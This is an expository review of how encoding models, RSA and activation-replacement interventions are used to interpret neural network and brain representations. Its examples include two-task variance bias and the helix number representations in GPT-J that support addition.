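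Christophel, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding modelling for working memory research*, simulated brain activity with various kinds of tuning and fitted encoding models of various shapes to it. Many differently shaped models fitted the activity reliably, so a good fit alone revealed little about the representational geometry. Comparing the explained variance of two or more models, however, reliably identified the true one. This is encouraging, but the true model was among the candidates, and the comparison can only distinguish models that make different predictions. It could not distinguish Gardner and Liu's two sets of channels, which explain identical variance.

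In *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging*, Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019) reply to Gardner and Liu by pointing out that the same ambiguity affects nearly all model-based analyses. A visual neuron's receptive field, for instance, is a map of the places where a stimulus makes it respond. A Fourier transform turns this map into a sum of waves that fits the data equally well, yet researchers don't regard receptive fields as arbitrary. In their view, a result is interpretable if the researcher states the features and has good reasons for choosing them. They agree that such a result shows one possible depiction of the population's activity rather than *the* representation.

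They also simulated two conditions, with neural responses 1.8 times as large in the second. The analysis detected the increase with both the single-peaked and the two-peaked channels. A comparison that uses the same features in both conditions can therefore give the same result when those features are rewritten in another form. One example is the finding that tuning wav2vec2 for speech recognition raises the contribution of the phonetic set. Rewriting the phone columns would barely change that contribution, either before or after tuning.

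The reply is persuasive about how to use such models, but it does not rebut the argument that the inference is a fallacy. Good reasons for choosing a basis (a particular list of features for a given subspace) have to come from evidence other than the fit, such as physiology.

### Single-unit tuning and sparsity

The activity of single units may provide such reasons. Consider two layers with two units each, where the units follow a and b in the first layer and the rotated features c and d in the second. Both layers have the same G and the same distances between inputs, so no method based on the second moment can distinguish them. But in the first layer one unit responds to pitch and the other to loudness, while in the second both units respond to mixtures of the two.

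The researcher can reveal this difference by penalising the sum of the absolute weights instead of the squared weights. For a unit that follows a, the penalty is then 1 when the features are (a, b) and 1/√2 + 1/√2 ≈ 1.41 when they are (c, d). The penalty is smaller for the description in which each unit needs few features, which is (a, b) for the first layer and (c, d) for the second.

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte describe the same possibility in terms of higher moments, statistics that capture the shape of a distribution beyond its variances and covariances. A hypothesis might state that units respond to condition A or condition B but rarely to both. Most neurons in primary visual cortex, for example, respond to one part of the visual field rather than several separate parts. Such tuning corresponds to a non-normal distribution of weights. They cite Norman-Haignere and colleagues, who used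 a gamma distribution of weights instead of a normal one in a related method.

Sparsity can thus single out one set of features, but only if the units have such tuning. If the weights on a and b are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, so are the weights on c and d, and neither description is sparser. A penalty on absolute weights may still give one set a slightly better score by chance. To check for this, a researcher could rotate the layer's units at random and refit. Rotation leaves G unchanged, so a lead that disappears must have depended on the tuning of single units. The groups of BERT units that are each dominated by one grammatical feature suggest that some layers would pass this check, at least for simple sentences.

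It is less clear whether the units' own axes matter to the network. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte note that if a downstream neuron can read the whole population with any weights, the second moment determines what it can decode, and concentrating information in a few neurons makes no difference. Where a layer's activations go straight into a linear map, changing the next weights could cancel a rotation of the units and leave the output the same. This is no longer possible when a nonlinear function is applied to each unit separately.

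*Contravariance Theory* (2026) calls a good match under linear regression "weak alignment" and a match between networks' privileged axes "strong alignment". It relates the two mathematically and argues that networks should be strongly aligned when they find minimal solutions to hard tasks. If trained networks come close to such solutions, their axes would be less arbitrary than regression allows them to be. But the argument is about matches between two networks, and the axes they share need not correspond to any feature that linguists have named.

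### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also test the whole procedure on a system whose structure they know. In *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023), Han, Poggio and Cheung used artificial networks in place of the brain. They tried to identify a target network's architecture by predicting its activations from those of six candidate networks, using each layer of a candidate as a feature set.

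Three candidates were convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), which apply the same small filters across an image. The others were CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections; ViT-B/32, a transformer; and MLP-Mixer-B/16, which alternates between mixing information across image patches and across features. The target had the same architecture and training images as one of the candidates, but usually a different random starting point. For MLP-Mixer, the target and the matching candidate were identical.

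Han and colleagues showed the networks 3,200 images of synthetic objects and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. They predicted each unit's activations with ridge regression, correlated the predictions with the actual activations on held-out images, and took the median correlation over units. Each candidate was scored by its best layer. Conditions were much better than in brain research because the activations contained no noise and the correct architecture was always available.

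The correct architecture had the highest median score for most target layers, but a different architecture scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case, CORnet-S scored highest when the target was ResNet18, which would lead a researcher to infer recurrent connections in a network that has none. For other layers, the correct architecture did not score significantly higher than a wrong one.

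Han and colleagues repeated the test with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a method closely related to RSA that compares two networks' geometries without fitting weights. The correct architecture then scored highest for every target, though some others came close. The correct architecture's lead was much clearer when they used all of a target's units instead of a sample.

They also asked a broader question, whether the scores could identify a type of architecture when the exact one was missing. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers as candidates for three targets. These are the numbers of target layers for which the two types did not differ significantly:

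| Target | Regression | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 6 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 1 | 7 |

Even where the averages differed, the scores of individual networks overlapped across almost all layers. A researcher who tested only one network of each type could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

Photographs and synthetic objects separated the correct architecture from the others better than images of texture and noise did. Han and colleagues recommend more natural images, but the texture set had only 135 images and the other sets had at least 3,000, so the number of images may explain part of the difference.

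Some of these errors come from interpreting the score, not from the score itself. A feature set consists of a network's activations, and two architectures trained on the same images may develop similar ones. If CORnet-S's activations span nearly the same space as ResNet18's, a high score correctly reflects that similarity, but it doesn't justify a claim about recurrent connections.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a test with realistic noise, using human judgments instead of neural activity. People had looked at three photographs at a time and chosen the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million of these choices, adjusting each network's representation with a linear transformation. They then had each fitted network generate artificial choices, as variable as people's, and fitted all 20 networks from scratch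 to each set. The network that generated the choices should have predicted them best, but even with millions of choices it did so less than 80 percent of the time (chance was 5 percent).

Avitan and Golan predict the similarities between images as YMMᵀYᵀ, where Y holds the network's activations and M is the fitted transformation. This is YΩYᵀ with Ω = MMᵀ. Fitting M therefore means choosing Ω to suit the data, so different networks can approach the same second-moment matrix G, which helps explain the result. The errors were systematic, with some networks winning too often. They were mainly associated with how much the transformation changed the geometry and with the effective dimensionality of the transformed representation. More flexible fitting improved the predictions of human choices but made the networks harder to tell apart.

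*Measuring the Measures* (2025) found a similar trade-off when comparing networks directly. It tested how often a score ranks two networks from the same family as more similar than two from different families. RSA did so about 93 percent of the time, a method that allows only rotations 90 percent, and unrestricted linear regression 81 percent. Regression's lower score is consistent with the algebra, since an unrestricted linear map can remove differences in geometry that a rotation preserves.

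Recovering the geometry would still not determine the network's function. Suppose a network has two linear layers, where the first multiplies the input by a matrix A and the second multiplies the result by a matrix B. The output depends only on the product BA. Replacing A with PA and B with BP⁻¹, for any invertible matrix P, can change the geometry of the layer in between but leaves every output the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses linear networks and finds that RSA reliably reflects a shared function only when further constraints on the solution force a unique similarity matrix. Different constraints can force different matrices, even when the networks compute the same function.

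## Explained variance and what the network uses

The features that explain most of a layer's variance don't necessarily matter most to what the network does, though researchers who rank feature sets by R² often assume they do. Later layers can give a small signal a large weight. In the layer with activations 3a and b, for example, weights of 1/3 and 1 in the next layer would give both properties equal influence on the output.

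### Two tasks learned equally well

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on several independent tasks at once to see whether each task would take up a similar share of the activity. In the simplest experiment, each input was a list of 32 entries, each zero or one. The easy task was to report the value of a fixed entry, and the hard task was to report whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network computed both answers as weighted sums of the activations in its penultimate layer, and after training it got both right on every held-out test input.

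They then fitted an encoding model for each task, predicting the penultimate-layer activations from the correct answer alone. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the experiment again for neuroscientists, reports that the answer to the easy task explains over 50 percent of the variance and the answer to the hard task only around 5 percent.

Size, correlation and noise can't explain this gap, because each feature set has a single column, the two columns are statistically independent, and the activations contain no measurement noise. The comparison correctly shows that the activations vary about ten times as much with the easy answer as with the hard one. But it would be wrong to conclude that the layer processes only the easy task, since it also performs the hard one.

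Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network uses both features. For each task, they took the difference between the activations predicted for the two possible answers and added multiples of it to the layer's activations. Adding a large enough multiple of the easy task's difference flipped every easy answer and didn't change the hard answers. Adding the hard task's difference did the reverse, unless the multiple was extremely large. Smaller multiples were enough to flip the hard answers.

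This follows from the R² values. When a feature has two equally common values, the variance it explains is a quarter of the squared distance between its two average activation patterns. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means the distances differ by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The hard answer's two patterns are closer together, so the output has to be more sensitive to movement between them.

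Giving every dimension equal importance, regardless of its variance, would not solve the problem. The network has only two outputs, each a weighted sum, so at most two dimensions of the layer's activity can affect the answers. Lampinen and colleagues point out that weighting all dimensions equally would mostly promote noise.

Other methods that depend on variance have the same bias. When the researchers kept only the layer's two largest principal components, the network did the easy task perfectly but performed at chance on the hard task. It did better than chance on the hard task only when they kept at least four. RSA, which compares distances between activations, made a network trained on both tasks look very similar to one trained only on the easy task. Networks trained only on the hard task didn't look particularly similar even to one another.

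### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

One cause of the gap is the order in which the network learns the tasks. It learns the easy task almost at once and the hard one much later. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard task first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. In ordinary training, the variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned the easy task, especially while performance on the hard task was improving fastest.

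Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. Suppose it has to output whether exactly one of two entries is 1. It could detect "at least one" and "both", then subtract the second from the first. Or it could detect "only the first" and "only the second", then add them. Both methods give the right answer but produce different intermediate activations. A single column for the answer captures only the part of this activity that differs on average between "yes" and "no".

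To include the rest, the researchers replaced the hard answer with 16 columns, one for each combination of the four relevant entries. The gap stayed large when the network had learned both tasks together but disappeared when it had learned the hard task first. In some of those hard-first cases, the hard task's columns explained slightly more variance. The extra columns can also pick up activity that varies with the four entries without helping to compute the answer, so the larger score is an upper estimate of the hard task's share.

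Explained variance also depends on how often a feature occurs. Features present in 10 percent of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. Part of the difference arises because a column that is 1 in 10 percent of rows has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for an evenly split column. Even if both features shifted the activations equally far, the rare one would explain only 36 percent as much variance. In transformers, features that came earlier in the network's output, or that had more possible values, also tended to explain more variance near the output.

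The bias sometimes favours a harder feature. In ordinary convolutional networks trained to report the colour, shape and texture of objects, activity varied most with colour, the easiest of the three. In ResNets, which add shortcut connections between layers, activity varied most with shape, although they too learned colour first. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, could also reverse the bias when the researchers combined it with the common optimizer Adam and trained the network until it stopped improving. A standard correction for simplicity would therefore make some comparisons worse. In the small networks, the researchers could remove the gap only because they knew every relevant input pattern and could change the training.

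### Computing with encrypted activity

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how poorly a system's activity can reflect the computation it performs. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them. Each step produces an encrypted result, which decrypts to the result the ordinary calculation would have reached at that step.

A toy version of homomorphic encryption can add two numbers while hiding them. To hide 3 and 4, a machine adds a random key to each and keeps only the last two digits. With keys of 58 and 71, it stores 61 and 75, which add up to 136, stored as 36. The keys add up to 129, which becomes 29, and subtracting 29 from 36 gives the answer, 7. If the machine draws new keys each time, with every value from 0 to 99 equally likely, the stored numbers are statistically independent of the original ones. An encoding model based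 on the original numbers would then explain none of the variance in the stored numbers, even though the machine is adding the originals. Fully homomorphic schemes extend this from addition to arbitrary computations.

Homomorphic encryption proves that a system can compute with features without storing them in any simple form. But it is weak evidence about trained networks, because it is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such constraints may push brains and artificial networks towards simpler formats.

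They also defend analysing representations. The easy feature does control one of the network's answers, and the network trained on both tasks resembles the one trained on the easy task because they share part of their computation. In their view, the biases limit what researchers can conclude from such analyses but don't make the conclusions false. The danger is that researchers keep finding strong, simple signals and stop looking for weak ones.

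Variance can also influence what a network learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the penultimate activations to predict a label that depended equally on the easy and hard features. When both features predicted the label well, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues also cite a study by Fel and colleagues, which found that simpler features tended to matter more to the decisions of a ResNet trained on ordinary photographs. Features that explain a lot of variance may therefore often be important in networks trained on natural data, but a low R² is still a poor reason to dismiss a feature.

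### What an observational fit says about causes

An encoding model can support some causal conclusions without any intervention on the network. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) work out which ones in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. They distinguish experiments on a stimulus, which comes before the brain activity, from experiments on a response, which comes after it. Under their definition, activity X causes a response R if an intervention that set X to different values would change R.

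If an encoding model shows that activity X depends statistically on a stimulus S, then either S causes X, X causes S, or something else causes both. When the experimenter chooses the stimulus at random, S must cause X, though it may do so indirectly, through another region.

An encoding model is less informative for a response. Activity that comes before a movement can't be caused by it, but the two may have a common cause. If region 1 controls both the movement and region 2, activity in region 2 will predict the movement even though changing that activity would not affect the movement. An encoding model of responses therefore identifies only potential causes.

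Weichwald and colleagues draw more conclusions by combining encoding and decoding. They call a measurement relevant in encoding if it varies with the stimulus or response, and relevant in decoding if leaving it out makes the stimulus or response harder to predict from the remaining measurements.

| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | For a random stimulus | For a response |
|---|---|---|---|
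| Yes | Not tested | An effect | Possibly a cause |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but helps interpret other activity | Not a cause, but helps interpret other activity |

The features of a network's input correspond to the stimulus, and its output corresponds to the response. The activations can't cause the input, but a feature and the activations may still share a common cause unless the researcher varies the feature at random. In recorded speech, for instance, grammar and sound both depend on the choice of word. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by making their features independent.

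The rules also assume faithfulness, which means that causes never cancel out so exactly that they leave no statistical trace. The hard task violates this assumption. Suppose the 32 entries are independent coin flips, and a unit's activation matches the correct answer exactly. Changing any one of the four relevant entries always changes the activation. Yet the activation is statistically independent of each entry, because the other three make the total odd or even equally often. A researcher who applied the second rule to single entries would wrongly conclude that none of them affects the unit.

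If two units in a noiseless network both copy a stimulus feature exactly, a decoder needs only one of them. The third rule would then classify both as indirect effects, although neither passes the feature to the other. This redundancy is less of a problem in noisy brain recordings than in an artificial network.

Even when the rules work perfectly, a researcher has to change the activations to find out whether the network uses the feature.

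### Replacing activations with predictions

To run such a test, a researcher can put an encoding model's predictions back into the network:

1. Fit an encoding model to one layer, using the chosen feature set.
2. Run the network on an input and overwrite the layer's activations with the model's prediction.
3. Let the later layers run as usual and record the output.
4. Repeat this with rival feature sets, with the actual activations, and with the layer's average activations.

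If the network behaves the same way after the predicted activations replace the real ones, the predictions contain enough of the information the later layers use. The score then depends on how the network uses the activations instead of on their variance.

Each output of the two-task network is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations, so a researcher can work out in advance what would happen if an encoding model's predictions replaced those activations. With predictions from the easy feature, the network would still do the easy task perfectly, but it would give the same answer to the hard task every time and be right about half the time. The reverse would happen with predictions from the hard feature. Each encoding model preserves exactly one of the two behaviours, although one has an R² above 0.5 and the other about 0.05.

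Sexton and Love earlier used a related test to compare artificial networks with brains, replacing a network's activations with ones predicted from brain recordings. Lampinen and colleagues consider this stronger than correlation alone, but note that it tests only whether the recordings contain what the network needs. Researchers would have to intervene on the brain to find out whether the network captures everything the brain needs. Researchers who study an artificial network can test predictions of its activity in that same network.

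### Candidate functions of a number

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) used this test to study how language models represent numbers. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters, all 10,000 additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent correctly. Each number was a single token, and X contained that token's activations in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

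To find candidate features, they first looked for patterns in GPT-J's activations. The largest principal component rose almost in a straight line as the input number went from 0 to 99. A Fourier analysis, which breaks a sequence down into repeating waves, found strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because it was also prominent and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

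They then compared three feature sets for a number a:

| Feature set | Columns | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | a, a², a³, …, a⁹ | Smooth changes with the number's size |
| Circle | cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 | Position in four repeating cycles |
| Helix | The circle columns and a itself | Repeating cycles plus size |

With T = 10, the cosine and sine columns each have the same value at 7, 17 and 27. With T = 2, the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, but the sine is 0 for all whole numbers, so only eight of the full helix's nine columns vary.

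For each layer, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components and fitted the weights by linear regression, which makes this an ordinary encoding model. They compared the models by how much of the network's behaviour each one restored, rather than by R².

Suppose the network is computing 62 + 25, but the researcher wants it to treat the first number as 17, which would make the answer 42. The researcher records the network's logit for 42, replaces the activations for "62" with the encoding model's prediction for 17, and measures how much the logit rises. A logit is the score a network gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged the increase over 100 pairs of problems, using only problems the network could solve.

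They compared the fits with two baselines. One inserted the actual activations for the desired number, and the other inserted only their nine largest principal components. The table shows the average increase for GPT-J at whichever layer gave the highest value:

| Task | Actual activations | Helix | Circle | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second number | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
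| Subtract 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Divide by 5 and round down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Find the remainder after dividing by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix restored about 86 percent as much as the actual activations did, and the polynomial restored 37 percent as much. Both have nine columns, so the number of columns can't explain the helix's advantage. The small difference between the helix and the circle suggests that GPT-J mainly uses the repeating components when it adds.

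The comparison with principal components shows most directly that explaining more variance doesn't always mean capturing more of what the network uses. Nine principal components have the highest pooled R² that any nine-dimensional description can reach on the data used to compute them. Yet the helix with four periods, which also has nine dimensions, clearly did better in the addition experiment. It must therefore have kept more of what the network needs for addition, while keeping no more of the variance.

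Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix on 80 percent of the numbers and used it to replace the activations for the other 20 percent, and it still beat the principal components. When they fitted it to numbers in a random order, the replacement had no useful effect, so the functions aren't flexible enough to fit any arbitrary assignment of numbers to activations. Removing only the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole layer's activations did.

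Another of their experiments shows that a high R² can be misleading. They fitted a straight line to the first 50 principal components of GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. When they used positions on this line to add, fewer than 20 percent of the sums below 100 were correct, compared with over 80 percent for GPT-J itself. The numbers have a variance of about 833, so if the line is used to read off a number's value, an R² of 0.997 leaves an error variance of 2.5, or a typical error of 1.6. That error is small compared with the range of the numbers, but large enough to make most sums wrong.

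### How GPT-J adds

The researchers then fitted helix functions of the sum a + b to the activations for the last token before the answer. At some layers, these nine columns restored more of the behaviour than 27 principal components. The researchers conclude that GPT-J adds with a "Clock" algorithm, named after the way two rotations of a clock hand add up. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, bring the helices for a and b to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

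They also described the inputs to about 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons with similar periodic functions. When they replaced these inputs with their predicted values and set all other neurons to their averages, they got roughly 75 percent of the performance they had with the selected neurons' actual inputs. This test is more detailed than fitting one layer because it covers part of the process that builds and reads the helix.

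But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the network uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but acknowledge that they haven't shown it. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1-8B, which probably uses a modified algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier argued that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb carried out by particular neurons. The periodic fits are evidence that the network represents numbers in an orderly format, but they don't rule out a mixture of methods for combining those numbers.

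### Days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem with calendars. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday, or which month is four months from January. Of the 49 day questions, Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama answered 29. Of the 144 month questions, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143.

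In both models, the activations for the starting day or month formed a circle. To test whether the models used this circle, Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a decoding probe that predicted a point on a circle. They then reversed the probe to convert the point for a different day into activations, and set all other activity to its average. Reversing a decoding probe doesn't generally give the same activations as fitting an encoding model, but the intervention tests a similar claim. In the early layers, the intervention changed the answer almost as much as inserting all the activations for the other day.

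Intervening on the circle usually also had a larger effect than inserting the five principal components for the other day. This comparison is less informative than the one for addition. The circle lies within those five components, so it can't carry information about the new day that they lack. But inserting the components left the rest of the activations unchanged, and these could still carry information about the old day. The circle intervention averaged that information away. A fairer baseline would insert the five components and average everything else.

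They also tried points inside and outside the circle that don't correspond to any day. Mistral's answer mostly depended on the point's angle, which suggests the model represents the day by its angle on the circle.

GPT-2 shows why such interventions are necessary. It also has circles for days and months, but it answered only 8 of the 49 day questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. An encoding model based on a circle could explain part of GPT-2's activity even though GPT-2 doesn't successfully use that circle for this task.

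To study the answer itself, Engels and colleagues built an encoding model step by step, a method they call explanation via regression. They predicted the activations from simple functions of the question, looked for patterns in the errors, and added functions that described those patterns. They then removed everything the regression could explain using separate columns for the starting day and the number of days. The remaining activity in one of Mistral's later layers formed a clear circle, ordered by the correct answer.

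The day questions are well suited to this because each possible answer occurs exactly once with each starting day and once with each number of days. The answer columns are therefore uncorrelated with the others, and there is no shared variance to divide. In one attention head in layer 28, adding the answer columns raised R² from 0.39 to 0.73. With only 49 questions, overfitting could account for some of this. If the researchers scored the model on the same questions they used for fitting, adding six columns of noise instead would raise R² to about 0.49 on average. The observed 0.73 is well above that, but smaller gains in other heads are harder to interpret.

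Engels and colleagues say that once the chosen functions explain most of the variance, they are all that the activations represent. The two-task network is a counterexample, since a feature with 5 percent of the variance can control half of the output. They also infer the circle for the answer from regression, without replacing the activations with the regression's predictions. They have better evidence for the starting day, where they did intervene.

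### What a successful replacement leaves undecided

Equivalent feature sets also give identical results when a researcher replaces the network's activity with the predictions from each set. This replacement can show that a subspace is sufficient for a task, but not which columns best describe the subspace.

The helix's columns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 depend only on a number's last digit, so a researcher could replace them with ten columns, one for each digit, and reproduce the helix's predictions exactly. The digit columns can also express patterns that the helix can't. If those patterns don't improve the predictions, the helix is the more compact description. But the helix's success alone doesn't show that "trigonometry" describes the activations better than "last digit and approximate size".

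A mechanism can also be sufficient without being the only one. Suppose two parts of a layer, p and q, are both +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, and the network's answer depends on the sign of p + q. Setting q to its average of 0 leaves every answer correct, although the network normally uses both. Setting p to −5 makes every answer negative, whatever q is. Lampinen and colleagues warn that strong interventions like the second can hide other mechanisms, a problem called causal preemption. The experiment that removed the helix helps check for other mechanisms, because a separate backup for addition should have kept working without the helix.

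The choice of output measure matters too. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how far the score for the right answer rose, but the scores for wrong answers can rise with it. If the right answer is 42, a fit that preserved only the last digit might also raise the scores for 32 and 52. This is a realistic concern because more than 70 percent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. When the researchers switched off some of GPT-J's neurons, the average score for the right answer went up while accuracy went down.

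Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers often find the features they test by looking for strong patterns in the activations. The helix was found this way, since its functions came from the largest principal component and the strongest waves. Interventions can confirm that such a feature matters, but researchers may never consider testing a weak one. In their later paper, Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known features account for. Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests on other arithmetic tasks do this on a small scale. The helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, which they take as a sign that GPT-J's activations for numbers may have structure that the helix misses.
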